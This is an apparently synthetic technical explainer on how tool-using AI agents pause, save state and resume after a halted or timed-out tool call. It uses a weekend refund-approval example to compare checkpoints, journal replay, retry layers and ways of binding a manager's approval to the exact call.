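# Pausing and resuming tool-using AI agents after a halted action

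## What a halted tool call is

A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop, where it can call tools and read their results. Some tools only look things up. Others have side effects, which are changes outside the agent, such as a payment, an email or a deleted file. A halted call is a tool call that stopped before the run had a confirmed result. The call may have been refused or may still be waiting for approval, the service may not have answered in time, or the process running the agent may have stopped. Whoever resumes the run has to find out whether the action is allowed and whether it has already happened.

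Halts matter most in long runs. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and then waits three weeks for the goods. In that time the agent's process may restart, calls to suppliers may fail, and messages may arrive late, twice or never.

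### The agent loop

A model produces only text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes an arrangement in which the model emits a structured request, ordinary code carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The harness is the program around the model that handles this process by checking, sending and recording the model's tool calls.

1. The harness sends the model the conversation so far, with a description of each available tool.
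2. The model replies with a tool call, which consists of the tool's name, a set of arguments and an identifier.
3. The harness checks the call. It may find the arguments malformed, find a rule that forbids the call, or find that a person has to approve it first.
4. The harness dispatches the call, meaning that it sends the call to the service that will carry it out.
5. The service answers. The harness writes the result into the transcript under the call's identifier and sends the longer conversation back to the model.

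The loop ends when the model replies without a call. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes much the same sequence and lists issuing refunds among the things a tool might do. Its outline, like Anthropic's, goes directly from receiving a call to executing it. The check in step 3 is left to the application, and approvals and refusals happen at that step.

Each call has an identifier because a model can propose several calls in one turn. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* specifies that each result repeats the identifier of the call it answers and can carry an error flag. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions drawn mainly from building one desktop harness, adds that every call must end up with exactly one result, even when calls finish out of order. A halted call returns no result, so the harness has to supply a stand-in. The model's next step depends on whether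 the stand-in is worded as "refused", "did not run" or "outcome unknown".

A tool call's identifier only labels that request in the transcript. If the model proposes the same refund again an hour later, the second call gets a new identifier, and a harness that compares only identifiers will treat it as a separate refund.

### A refund over a weekend

We will use an invented example throughout. A retailer's agent must refund 480 dollars on order 4417 and then email the customer that the money is on its way. Refunds of this size need a manager's approval. The model proposes the refund on Friday afternoon, and the harness holds the call and notifies the manager, but she has already gone home. The server restarts on Saturday, and the manager answers on Monday morning.

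In one version she refuses because the customer never returned the goods. In the other she approves, and the harness sends the refund to the payment service, but the call times out because no answer comes back within the time the harness allows. The email depends on the refund in both versions, and it would be false if sent after a refusal.

### What can halt a call

Most halted tool calls have one of six causes: a person's refusal, a policy rule, a pending approval, an operator's stop, a timeout or a crash. Real harnesses make finer distinctions. Joshi sorts the ways a call can end into 13 classes, only one of which is an ordinary finish. Five are refusals from different sources, including a spending limit, a plug-in's veto and a mode that does not permit the action. A single class covers a person's "no", a permission rule, a safety check and a session in which nobody is present to ask.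 For resuming a run, all of these count as a refusal, meaning a decision by a person, rule or checker that the call must not run.

An approval request can stay pending indefinitely. A harness can keep waiting, or it can deny the request after a set time, which answers on the manager's behalf. Of the five harnesses whose approval handling Joshi observed, four wait without a limit, though these observations come from Joshi's own notes, which give no version numbers or dates. An expired approval request differs from a timed-out call because the request expires before anything has left the harness, while the call times out after dispatch.

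A command that the harness reports as aborted or timed out may still run and take effect. In each of three runs, Joshi interrupted a 30-second command after four seconds. The harness immediately reported it as aborted before completion, but the command kept running and completed its side effect. In a single further run, the harness reported a command with a three-second limit as timed out, but the command kept running, completed its side effect and held up the turn for 45 seconds.

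Stops are common enough to plan for. In about three weeks of one person's use of the same harness, Joshi counted 320 completed turns (a turn is the work that follows one message), 40 turns that the person stopped, and eight exits of the program that runs the loop. These counts are lower bounds, and the software was changing at the time.

### Four conditions at restart

What to do after a halt depends on which of four conditions the call is in at the restart. The cause of the halt doesn't determine that condition, because the same cause can interrupt the loop at different points. At Saturday's restart, the refund is waiting for a manager. If the restart happened on Monday, one second after dispatch, the payment service might or might not have already made the refund.

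| Condition | May the call run? | Has the refund happened? | Effect of simply sending the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awaiting a decision | Nobody has said | No | The refund goes out without approval |
| Refused | No | No | The refund goes out against the manager's decision |
| Approved but not dispatched | Yes | No | The refund goes out once, as intended |
| Dispatched, outcome unknown | Yes, once | Unknown | The customer may receive 960 dollars |

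In the last row, the uncertainty is about what the call has done. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a test of how models choose after a timeout, distinguishes three possibilities: the call failed before it executed, it is still running, or it finished but does not yet show up in later queries. Sending the call again completes the task in the first case and creates a duplicate in the other two. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026), a preprint that injects crashes into an agent's tool calls, describes a problem with each way of responding. Retrying may apply a change twice, assuming success may hide the fact that the change never took place, and stopping leaves it unclear whether it did.

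A refused call clearly had no effect, because it was never sent. A call that timed out had permission, but its outcome is unknown. Neither should be retried automatically. Monday's refused call should go out only if someone with the authority to approve it decides to. Retrying Monday's timed-out call requires evidence of what the payment service did, or a way to repeat the call that cannot pay twice.

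A single "retry" button is therefore right for only one of the four conditions in the table and risks harm in the other three. A blanket ban on retries also fails, because a customer whose refund the manager approved just before a crash would never get the money.

A harness can record one of these conditions as another. In one fault that Joshi records, a process shuts down while an approval request is open and responds to the request with "cancel", which the restarted harness treats as a refusal. In the weekend case, the model would receive a refusal on Saturday, before the manager had seen the request. After a crash, Joshi's harness also labels a call that never started "outcome unknown". This second error is safer because it leads to an unnecessary check, whereas the first closes a request that still needs an answer.

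Even a careful record can't always distinguish the third condition from the fourth. Xu's system reserves an entry for each authorized action and marks it "in flight" just before dispatch. If the system crashes after the reservation but before the mark, the call was never sent. A crash after the mark could have happened before or after the call was sent, so the entry has to count as unknown. Marking the call only after dispatch would be worse, because a crash between the two steps would leave a sent refund recorded as unsent, and a restart would pay it again.

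### Four levels of retry

Most repeats start without anyone pressing a retry button. Any of four levels of the software can start one, and each level works from different information.

The lowest layer is the network client, the library that sends a request to a service and waits for the reply. Many clients automatically resend a request when no reply arrives. The client has access only to the request, not to the approval or the transcript, and the model isn't notified that a second request went out. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested automatic client retries in a sandbox of six simulated services with injected faults. Adding them cut the share of episodes in which every required action took effect exactly once from 72% to 50%.

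A workflow engine or job queue often sits above the client, starting runs and restarting those that fail to finish. *Durable Agents* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, describes how restarting can go wrong. The worker process dies, the queue gives the same job to another worker, and the agent begins again from step one. If step seven issued a refund, the agent plans its way back to that step and issues the refund again. Checkpoints and journal replay, two ways of saving a run's progress, exist partly to prevent this.

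The harness is the third level. It holds the decisions and the transcript, so it is best placed to tell the four conditions apart, but its count of how often something was sent can still be wrong. When the model provider was overloaded, Joshi's harness made six rounds of attempts, and its request layer tried three times in each round. The provider received 18 requests, while the log showed "after 3 attempts". Repeating a request to a model wastes only time and money, but two such layers would multiply attempts at a payment call in the same way.

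Finally, the model itself can propose the call again. This is helpful when the call lacks a required argument, and Anthropic says its model Claude tries two or three times with corrections before giving up. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a proposal for tools in business software, lists less welcome triggers: a timeout, an ambiguous result, or the loss of earlier conversation, including the record of the action, when the transcript outgrows what the model can take in. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a study of rule-based guards for tool calls, found that agents often issue the same call again when it is denied without explanation.

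A safeguard at one level does not constrain the other levels. If the harness records Monday's refusal and does not resend the call, the model may still propose the refund again under a new identifier. A queue that restarts the job from an older saved state may also bring back a run in which the manager has not yet answered.

### At most once, at least once, exactly once

Engineers describe what a system promises about repeats with three terms from distributed computing.

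- **At-most-once**: the action takes effect zero times or once. The sender sends a single request and never repeats it, so a lost request stays lost.
- **At-least-once**: the action takes effect once or more. The sender repeats the request until an acknowledgement arrives, so a lost acknowledgement can produce a duplicate.
- **Exactly-once**: the action takes effect one time, whatever gets lost on the way.

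For the approved refund, an at-most-once rule could leave the customer without the money, while an at-least-once rule could repeat the refund, paying 960 dollars in total. Job queues normally provide at-least-once delivery, which suits work that is harmless to repeat. Sending a request only once does not guarantee a single effect either. One of the faults in Li's sandbox is redelivery, in which the transport delivers a single request twice while the agent receives an ordinary success message.

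Exactly-once describes effects in the world, and Li's scoring defines it precisely. For each required effect, *n* is the number of times it should occur, *x* is the number of times it occurred during the run, and *l* is the number of those occurrences still in effect at the end. The task succeeds if *l* reaches *n* for every effect and the agent has damaged no unrelated record. It succeeds exactly once if *x* also never exceeds *n*. Suppose order 4417 needs one refund, and the agent issues two and then recovers one of the payments. Then *l* is 1 and *x* is 2, so the task succeeds, but not exactly once. This result is sensible because the second payment did leave the retailer's account.

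Some tools offer an "effectively-once" guarantee instead. The documentation of kassette, a small open-source library for resumable runs, bases this on two simpler guarantees: something restarts the run at least once, and a journal records each step's result at most once, so a restarted run skips the steps it has already completed. This covers only steps whose results reached the journal. If the payment service makes the refund and the process dies before writing the entry, the restarted run finds no result and the fourth condition applies again.

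All three guarantees assume that the action should happen. A refused call should take effect zero times (*n* = 0), but an at-least-once system that still holds the request will keep trying to carry out the unauthorized action unless the refusal is stored where the system has to check it.

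## Stopping a run and saving it so that it survives a restart

When the refund agent stops on Friday afternoon, the server holds the conversation, the proposed refund and the request to the manager in memory. Saturday's restart erases all of it unless the harness has saved a copy to disk. The harness must save different information depending on where in the loop the run stopped.

### Where a run can stop

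Before a model call, every earlier tool call has its result, so the harness can resume by sending the saved transcript to the model. If a crash happens at this point, the harness repeats at most one model call.

A run can stop after the model has proposed a call but before any service has received it, as with Friday's refund. The harness has to save the proposed call itself. If it saved only the conversation up to that point and asked the model again on Monday, the model might propose a different amount, and the manager's answer would not apply to the new call.

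While a tool is running, a crash leaves the outcome of the call unknown.

Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, has an experimental checkpoint feature that can pause at the two safer places. These are `after_model`, when the model has asked for tools that haven't run yet, and `after_tools`, when the tools have finished and the next model call hasn't begun. There is no checkpoint within the tool stage. If a turn contains three calls and the process dies after the second, the latest checkpoint is still `after_model`, just as if none of the calls had started. Strands leaves more detailed records to the component that runs the tools.

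Interrupts and cancellations override these checkpoints. If a tool pauses for human input, Strands reports an interrupt and skips `after_tools` for that cycle. If an operator cancels at either boundary, Strands reports the run as cancelled. A harness that saves its state only when a checkpoint appears would therefore not save it at these stops.

A service can also stop partway through a call to ask for more information. Under the 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tool services, the service does this by returning an interim result labelled "input_required" (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). The harness then sends the original request again with the answers attached. The outcome of the first request isn't in doubt, because the interim result shows that the service hasn't finished.

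### Why cancelling a call does not undo it

The harness can stop a call by not sending it, but once the call is sent, it can only ask the service to stop. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), the harness asks a service running as a local program to stop by sending it a message with the request's identifier and, optionally, a reason. The service should then stop working on the request and send no response. It may ignore the message if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished the work or can't cancel it.

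Because of network delay, a cancellation can arrive after the work is complete, and these rules don't reverse completed effects. If the payment service pays a refund at 9:00:02 and the cancellation arrives at 9:00:03, the customer keeps the money. The protocol recommends that user interfaces show when someone has requested a cancellation. "Cancellation requested" is a better label than "aborted", which Joshi's harness displayed while the command was still running.

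The same rules apply to timeouts. When a request passes its time limit, the harness should cancel it, stop waiting and ignore any later response. In the case of Monday's refund, ignoring a late "refund paid" message would lose evidence that the customer has the money. Since this is only a recommendation, a harness can log the late response without showing it to the model.

Over a network connection, the harness may have no late response to keep. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) covers services that the harness reaches over the web, which can stream progress messages before the final answer. Closing the response stream cancels the request. The service should then stop as soon as practical and must send nothing further about that request.

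Under the Model Context Protocol, the service must treat any disconnection as a cancellation, so a dropped connection has the same effect as a deliberate stop. The July revision removed the previous revision's method for reconnecting to a stream and collecting missed messages. A broken stream now loses the request, and the harness is supposed to send it again as a new request with a new identifier. This is harmless for a lookup, but a harness that automatically resent the refund request could pay the customer twice, and the payment service could not connect the two requests because their identifiers would differ.

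For long operations, the Model Context Protocol has an optional extension called *Tasks*. Under it, the service can answer a tool call immediately with a task identifier, and the harness then checks the task's status at intervals. The service must durably create the task before returning the identifier, so a query about the task will succeed. The extension recommends that harnesses store task identifiers durably, which lets a restarted harness check on those tasks.

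The service must acknowledge a request to cancel a task, but it need not stop the task, which can still end as "completed". The extension also lets the harness delete all its records of a task as soon as it sends the cancellation. A harness that handles payments should keep the task's identifier, because it may be the simplest way to find out whether the payment went through. It should also check how long the service keeps the task. The lifetimes in the specification's examples are one minute and one hour, so a harness that resumes after a weekend might find the task gone.

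### Several calls in one turn

Suppose the model proposes three calls: look up order 4417, refund $480, and email the customer. Only the refund needs approval. In the SDK that OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes, a call that needs approval doesn't run if it has no stored decision. The run pauses at the end of the turn and returns a list of all pending approvals.

A harness that runs the other calls before pausing would send the email on Friday, promising a refund that the manager hasn't approved. The tool calls don't indicate that the email depends on the refund. The cautious policy is to hold every call with a side effect if any call in the turn needs approval, and to run only lookups, though this delays some harmless actions. The alternative is to have the model propose the email in a later turn, after reading the result of the refund.

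A reviewer may also answer some requests and leave others. OpenAI's kit lets the resolved calls continue and keeps the unresolved ones pending, so the run pauses again. Each answer has to reach the right call, so LangGraph, LangChain's library for building agents, assigns an identifier to each of the questions from parallel branches, and the application returns a map from identifiers to answers. When an agent operates a computer screen, a single approval in OpenAI's kit may cover several actions, such as moving the pointer and clicking. An interface that displayed only the first action would hide part of what the reviewer is approving.

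Agents can call other agents as tools, and a call deep inside such a sub-agent may need approval. OpenAI's kit passes these requests up to the outermost run. After the reviewer decides there, the application resumes the outer run, and the kit passes the decision down to the nested one. Both levels can require approval, so a manager might first approve handing the case to a refunds sub-agent and later have to approve the refund that the sub-agent proposes. On resume, the kit finds each agent by its name, so duplicate names cause an error.

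### What the saved copy needs

| What to save | What can happen on Monday without it |
|---|---|
| The transcript | The model begins the task again |
| Pending calls, with exact arguments and identifiers | The model proposes a different refund from the one the manager saw |
| Decisions already given, including refusals | The harness asks again, or treats a refused call as undecided |
| Which calls the harness has dispatched | A sent refund looks the same as an unsent one |
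| The position of every sub-agent | The outer run resumes and the inner work starts over |
| Money, time and attempts used so far | Every limit starts again from zero |
| Versions of the program and its tools | New code misreads the old state |

Hosting platforms differ in how much of an agent's state they keep when they shut it down. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents* describes agents that the platform shuts down when idle and wakes when an event occurs. Stored data and scheduled tasks survive the shutdown, but variables in memory, running timers and open network requests are lost. The platform may remove an idle agent after roughly 70 to 140 seconds, so if an approval takes even five minutes, the process that requested it may be gone before it arrives. A reminder to the manager therefore has to be a scheduled task rather than an ordinary timer.

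The agent toolkits also save different things. A Strands checkpoint contains the loop position and cycle number but not the conversation, which the developer has to store separately. A crash between the two writes could leave a new position with an old conversation. OpenAI's saved run state keeps more in one place, including approvals, usage counts, unfinished sub-agent work and the application's own context data. Any password in the context data is saved too, so OpenAI advises developers to keep secrets out of that data.

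A restart can easily erase the record of how much of its budget a run has used, because many programs count from the start of the current process. Strands resets its usage metrics each time the application invokes the agent, and leaves the developer to add up the totals. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) is a benchmark whose agents work on research problems for 12 to 24 hours. It carries cost and time over from an interrupted run to the run that continues it, and adds the estimated cost of whatever was pending when a run crashed. One of its tasks allows ten dollars of model use, and an agent whose counter restarted at zero would get another ten dollars after every crash.

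Saved copies eventually need deleting. AWS's *AGENTREL03-BP03 Implement comprehensive state management and checkpoint-based recovery*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends an expiry time so that abandoned runs don't accumulate. The expiry time has to be longer than the longest wait for an approval, or there would be no run left to resume when the manager answers on Monday.

### Resuming from a checkpoint

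When a run reaches a stopping point, the harness writes the run's state to durable storage as a checkpoint, and the process can then end. Once the decision about the halted action arrives, any process with access to the storage can load the state, add the decision and continue the run.

In OpenAI's kit, the application converts the paused run's state to text and stores it in a file or database. Later it rebuilds the state from that text, marks each pending call as approved or rejected, and passes the state back to the same top-level agent. A rejection can include a message for the model. The reviewer can also approve or reject a tool for the rest of the run, and that choice is saved with the state. If the manager approved the refund tool for the rest of the run on Monday, the run could issue more refunds without her approving each one.

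LangGraph takes more care to use correctly. The developer lays out the agent as a graph of nodes, each an ordinary function. As LangChain's *Interrupts* explains, a node pauses by calling `interrupt()`, which raises a special exception. LangGraph catches the exception, saves the graph's state under a thread identifier and waits indefinitely. On resume, it runs the whole node again from its first line, rather than continuing from the line that paused, and this time `interrupt()` immediately returns the person's answer.

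Here is a node for the weekend refund that emails the manager and then waits for her.

```python
def refund_node(state):
    email_manager("Please approve: refund 480 dollars, order 4417")
    approved = interrupt("Refund 480 dollars on order 4417?")
    if approved:
        pay_refund(order=4417, amount=480)
    return {"approved": approved}
```

1. On Friday, the node emails the manager. It then reaches `interrupt()`, and LangGraph saves the state and stops.
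2. On Saturday, the server restarts. The state survives if LangGraph saved it to a database. If the developer used the in-memory storage that appears in many of LangChain's examples, the run is gone.
3. On Monday, the manager approves, and the application resumes the same thread with her answer.
4. LangGraph starts `refund_node` again from its first line, and the manager receives a second email asking her to approve what she has just approved.
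5. `interrupt()` returns her answer without pausing, and the node pays the refund.

The second email is only confusing, but if the node had issued a 20-dollar goodwill credit before the pause, the customer would have received 40 dollars.

LangChain suggests three fixes. The developer can put the side effect after the pause, but that doesn't work for an email that asks for the decision. The developer can also make the action idempotent, for example by setting a database record to "pending approval" instead of adding a new record each time. The third option is to put the side effect in its own node, which suits the manager's email best.

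```python
def notify_node(state):
    email_manager("Please approve: refund 480 dollars, order 4417")
    return {"notified": True}

def approval_node(state):
    return {"approved": interrupt("Refund 480 dollars on order 4417?")}

def pay_node(state):
    if state["approved"]:
        pay_refund(order=4417, amount=480)
    return state
```

With the nodes connected in this order, only `approval_node` runs again on Monday. It contains just the question, so the manager gets one email.

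In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a post on LangChain's forum, a developer who signs as Setu asks whether splitting nodes is the recommended way to handle this behaviour, and describes splitting as ceremony that the software forces on them. Setu had found an internal flag that shows whether a node is resuming, but LangGraph also sets it when it retries a node after an error. Code that relied on the flag couldn't distinguish a resume after an approval from an automatic retry.

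The same restart rule has further consequences:

- **Two approvals in one turn.** LangChain's full example of an email tool that asks before sending runs all the calls of a turn inside one node. If the model proposed two emails, the first approval would send the first email and pause at the second. The second approval would restart the node and send the first email again.
- **Answers that reach the wrong question.** When one node asks several questions, LangGraph matches answers to them by position. Suppose a node asks about the refund, then about a voucher if the customer qualifies, and then about the email. The customer doesn't qualify at first, so the manager's second "yes" is for the email. If the customer's status changes before the node restarts, that "yes" goes to the voucher question, which she has never seen.
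- **Questions inside a loop.** If a loop sends an email and asks again after each invalid answer, every resume replays the earlier rounds. By the third time of asking, the email has gone out 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 times. LangChain recommends one question per run of the node, with a route in the graph that returns to the node after an invalid answer.
- **Pauses inside sub-agents.** When a node calls another graph that pauses, both the outer node and the inner one start again from their first lines.
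- **Error handlers.** A handler broad enough to catch every exception also catches the one that signals the pause. The run then continues as though nobody had asked a question, and could reach the payment without an answer.

Splitting a node prevents repeats caused by a pause, but not those caused by a crash. If the process crashes after `pay_node` pays the refund but before LangGraph saves the node's result, a restart runs the node again. AWS therefore advises developers to make each step idempotent before adding checkpoints.

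### Resuming by journal replay

Journal replay also runs code again from the top, but it keeps a record of each step inside the program. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* defines durable execution as a method in which the runtime records the result of each step that interacts with the outside world. After a failure, the program runs again, skips the steps that already have recorded results and rebuilds its state from the record.

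Cloudflare's Workflows product is one example. In Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, an expense claim passes through a named step that validates it, a durable wait for approval and another named step that processes it. The weekend refund would run like this on the same pattern:

1. On Friday, the program calls the model inside a step. The engine writes the answer, including the refund's arguments, to the journal.
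2. The program emails the manager inside a second step, and the engine records that the step finished.
3. The program reaches the wait. The engine stores the wait, and the process can end.
4. On Monday, the manager's approval arrives, and the engine runs the program again from its first line.
5. At the model step and the email step, the engine finds results in the journal and returns them. It contacts neither the model nor the manager.
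6. The wait returns the approval. The refund step has no recorded result, so the engine runs it.

The manager gets only one email because the email is a recorded step. Splitting the LangGraph node has the same effect because it puts a checkpoint between the email and the pause.

Replay works only if the program takes the same path each time, so any operation whose result could change belongs inside a step. The model call is the most important case, because a model may respond differently to the same transcript. Clock times and random numbers also belong inside steps. Cloudflare's example creates its timestamp and random expense number this way, so a replay returns the original values. If the refund program generated its payment reference outside a step, a replay could send the same refund under a new reference, and the payment service would have no basis for recognising it as a repeat.

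Cloudflare's wait can last for months without keeping the agent running. The example sets a seven-day limit, after which the program can escalate the request or reject it. A companion example sends a reminder after four hours and escalates after 24. It would escalate a Friday afternoon request on Saturday, so a retailer with no weekend staff would want longer intervals.

| | Checkpoint | Journal replay |
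|---|---|---|
| What the system saves | The run's state at chosen points | The result of each step |
| How it resumes | Loads the latest state and continues from there | Runs the program again, using recorded results |
| What it may repeat | Work done since the latest saved point | Steps without a recorded result, and any code outside steps |
| What the developer has to ensure | A saved point between each side effect and the next pause | The same path on every run |

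Neither method can handle a call that was in progress at the crash. No result was saved for it, so the restarted run sends it again. To handle such calls, the harness needs a separate action record, which a later section describes.

### Calls without results, and runs that start over

A crash during a tool call leaves a transcript with a call but no result. The model's provider may reject such a transcript, so the harness has to repair it before resuming the run.

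Garikaparthi and colleagues save the conversation after each turn and, on resume, delete any tool calls at the end that have no result, to avoid confusing the model. This is reasonable in a sandbox, where repeating a training script wastes little more than computer time. But deleting Monday's refund call from the transcript would leave the model with no sign that the harness had sent it, and the model would probably propose the refund again.

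Cloudflare's *Durable recovery* describes a safer default in Think, the company's framework for chat agents. Think keeps the interrupted call and gives it an error as its result, so that the model doesn't silently run it again. Each repaired call must end with an output, an error or a denial. None of these means "unknown", and a model might treat a plain error as proof that the refund failed. The developer can customise the repair and should word the error to make clear that the harness sent the refund request but the outcome is unknown.

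Think also tries to continue interrupted turns automatically. By default it gives up after ten attempts or five minutes without progress. Cloudflare suggests that developers keep the partial output of a turn that began more than a few minutes ago, but decline to continue it. This is a sensible precaution for agents with side effects, because the facts the turn relied on may have changed.

Sometimes the saved run is intact but the software opens a new one. In ResearchGym, after its own retries had failed, OpenAI's coding agent Codex could silently start a new thread without the earlier context instead of exiting with an error. Garikaparthi and colleagues now watch for a failed turn followed by a thread with a different identifier, then terminate Codex and resume the original thread. They also raised the limit to 30 retries, with pauses of up to an hour, so that Codex would run out of retries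 less often.

Passing the wrong thread identifier can produce the same result in LangGraph, because an unrecognized identifier starts a new thread with an empty state. A fresh run of the refund agent would have no record of a refusal on Monday morning or a payment already made. When resuming a run, a harness should therefore stop with an error if it finds no saved state.

### Code that changes during the wait

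A run that waits from Friday to Monday may resume under a new version of the program. Suppose the refund tool took amounts in dollars on Friday, and the harness saved a call with the argument 480. If a weekend update switches the tool to cents, the resumed call refunds the customer $4.80 instead of $480, even though the harness saved the argument exactly.

Journal replay can also fail when the code changes before a run resumes. If the engine looks up recorded results by step name and an update renames a refund step that has already run, the program finds no result under the new name and issues the refund again. LangGraph matches answers to questions by their order within a node, so if an update adds a question near the top, the saved answers from that point on no longer match their questions.

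Strands rejects a checkpoint whose format version differs from the current one. This check would miss a change in what the refund tool does, because the format version would stay the same. OpenAI recommends that developers give their own code a version number, store it with the saved state and resume each state with the matching version of the code, if necessary by installing two versions of the SDK side by side. When OpenAI renamed its computer-control tool, it kept saved approvals valid under both the old preview name and the current one.

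Keeping old code available has a drawback, since the weekend update may have fixed a fault or lowered the refund limit. A run that resumes on the old version should still pass the current permission rules before it takes any action.

### Stop instructions that exist only in the conversation

When a harness shortens a long conversation to make room, an instruction to stop, or a refusal, can disappear.

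ResearchGym's agent shows how this could happen. When its conversation approaches 140,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), the harness prompts the model for a summary, then starts a new conversation containing only the user's original instructions and that summary. Garikaparthi and colleagues prompt the model to summarise its finished and remaining work, its understanding of the code, its approach, its observations and its next steps, but not any actions that someone has refused. A refusal that reached the model as a tool result would therefore survive only if the model included it in the summary. The benchmark doesn't test refusals, so this is a risk in the design, not an observed loss.

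Their method for resuming Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could lose a refusal even without summarizing the transcript. Claude Code's own resume function was unreliable during their tests, so they pasted the old transcript into a new session and cut it to 140,000 characters when necessary. Any refusal in the part they cut would be missing from the new session.

Better summaries would reduce this risk, but they would still depend on what the model includes. A harness that stores the stop in the run's saved state and checks it before every tool call can block the refund even when the manager's answer is no longer in the model's context.

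## Keeping the approved action unchanged during the wait

When the manager says yes on Monday, she is approving one payment of $480 for order 4417. Before the call reaches the payment service, the model, a reviewer, or software along the way may change it. The order may also change while the call stays the same. To keep the call unchanged, the harness can store it on Friday, tie the approval to the stored copy, and send that copy on Monday without having the model write the call again.

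### Tying the approval to one call

For the refund, the procedure runs as follows:

1. On Friday, the harness saves the complete call, including the tool's name and version and every argument. *Agent-First Tool API* also saves the records that the arguments refer to and the risk assessment.
2. The harness writes the call in a standard form, so that the same call always produces the same text.
3. It computes a digest, a short fingerprint of that text. Changing 480 to 481 produces a different digest.
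4. It shows the manager the stored call.
5. When she approves on Monday, the harness writes an approval record containing the digest, her identity, an expiry time and an identifier that works only once.
6. The harness loads the stored call, computes the digest again using the tool version now installed, and compares it with the approval record. It also checks that the approval has neither expired nor already served for a payment.
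7. It marks the approval as used and dispatches the stored call.

The standard form of the refund could look like this:

```json
{"arguments":{"amount":480,"currency":"USD","order":4417},"tool":"pay_refund","tool_version":3}
```

The approval record would then contain:

```json
{
  "approval_id": "a-9031",
  "call_digest": "<SHA-256 digest of the text above>",
  "approver": "refunds-manager",
  "approved_at": "Monday 09:10",
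  "expires_at": "Monday 17:00",
  "used": false
}
```

The version number guards against the weekend update that switched the refund tool from dollars to cents. Because the update installs version 4, the digests no longer match, and the harness requests a new approval instead of refunding $4.80.

The standard form should remove only differences that can't affect what the tool does, such as the order of the arguments or the spaces between them. It should keep the number 480 distinct from the text "480", because a tool may handle them differently. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing authorization rules for agents, matches each approval to the operation and the order, values, and types of its arguments. One version of Agenra compares digests, which assumes that two different calls never share a digest. Another avoids that assumption by comparing the calls themselves.

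A digest doesn't help if someone can change both the stored call and the approval record. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a comparison of approval features in agent toolkits, notes cases where the approval is protected against changes sent through the resume interface but not against changes made directly in storage. A harness can reduce this risk by keeping approval records where the agent's process can't write to them.

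The toolkits in that comparison treat arguments differently after an approval. OpenAI's kit rejects a resumed run whose arguments differ from the approved ones, and AutoGen's code executor runs exactly the approved code. Pydantic AI runs the arguments in a message history that the caller supplies. In CrewAI, developers can attach hooks, functions that run before a tool call, and a later hook can change arguments that an earlier one approved. The digest check should therefore be the last step before dispatch.

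Someone could also forge the message that resumes a run, so the server should check each resume message against the session's history before acting on it. *Agent interrupts* describes this check for Genkit, Google's agent toolkit.

### What the manager sees

The approval covers the stored call, so the request shown to the manager has to come from that call. *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals* (Holloran, 2026) warns against showing the model's own explanation. The same model wrote both the explanation and the call, and if a malicious message has misled the model, the explanation may still sound convincing.

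Holloran's example displays the real arguments alongside facts that ordinary code has looked up. A misplaced decimal point is obvious in "Refund $940.00 of $94.00" but not in "I'm processing the customer's refund." For order 4417, the harness could show the $480 refund, the order total, the amount already refunded and the customer's address.

Each call should have its own approval request. *Approve What, Exactly?* found that a single model turn raised 20 pending approvals in the five toolkits it examined that had a built-in pause. An "approve all" button would let the manager approve 20 payments after reading one. If the interface offers such a button, the harness should still create a separate record for each call, so that changing one call doesn't affect the approvals of the others.

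### Expiry and single use

An expiry time limits how long the harness can act on an old decision. The manager's approval at 09:10 might last until 17:00. If the payment system is down all day, the harness sends her a new request on Tuesday. Some toolkits leave the expiry time to the developer. Genkit's version for the Go programming language sets no expiry on a paused turn and requires only that the answer refer to a call in the latest model message.

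It is harder to guarantee that an approval works only once, because the record of its use can be lost. In five of the entries that *Approve What, Exactly?* compares, an approval works once within a run, but the call executes twice if someone rolls the run back to an earlier state and resumes it. Suppose the harness pays the refund at 09:11 and the server then restores a copy of the run from 09:10. The copy contains the approval but no record of its use, so the harness pays the refund again. Approval records therefore need to be stored outside the run's saved state, where restoring the run can't reset them.

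Sending an answer twice can also repeat the action. LangChain warns that when each call has its own approval request, one invalid answer in a group can leave the other requests marked as pending even though their tools have run. Answering those requests again runs the tools a second time. LangChain advises checking all the answers before sending them together, or sending them one at a time.

In the procedure above, the harness marks the approval as used before it dispatches the call. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that follows the same order. Once the approval is marked, a second worker, a retry or a replay can't use it again, even if a crash follows.

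This prevents a duplicate payment, but it can also stop the payment from being made at all. If the system crashes after marking an approval as used, the mark doesn't show whether the payment was made, as with Xu's "in flight" mark. Agenra also counts an approval as used when the tool fails, so a second attempt needs another approval.

### Asking the model to write the call again

A simpler harness could tell the model "the manager approved" and let it produce the refund call again. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested something close to this, using short scenarios about when an agent should act and when it should ask first. In one part of the benchmark, models worked on 48 scenarios with simulated tools. Whenever a model ended by asking the user a question, it received the reply "Yes, go ahead with that action." and could continue.

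The main analysis covers 227 such continuations from eight models. The model acted in 182, always calling the benchmark's intended tool. In most of the other 45, the model had asked a question that a plain yes doesn't answer. When it had simply asked for permission, it acted in 117 of 120 cases (97.5%), but after a question about timing it acted in only a third.

The arguments matched less often on an exact comparison. Of 122 calls whose arguments a program could check, 56 matched exactly, and 100 matched on a looser comparison that allowed for formatting. Two reviewers from Pochampally's lab then judged a sample of 40 calls, and both considered all 40 equivalent to the intended action. With a sample that small, the 95% interval runs from 91.2% to 100%, so up to nearly 9% of calls could still differ in substance.

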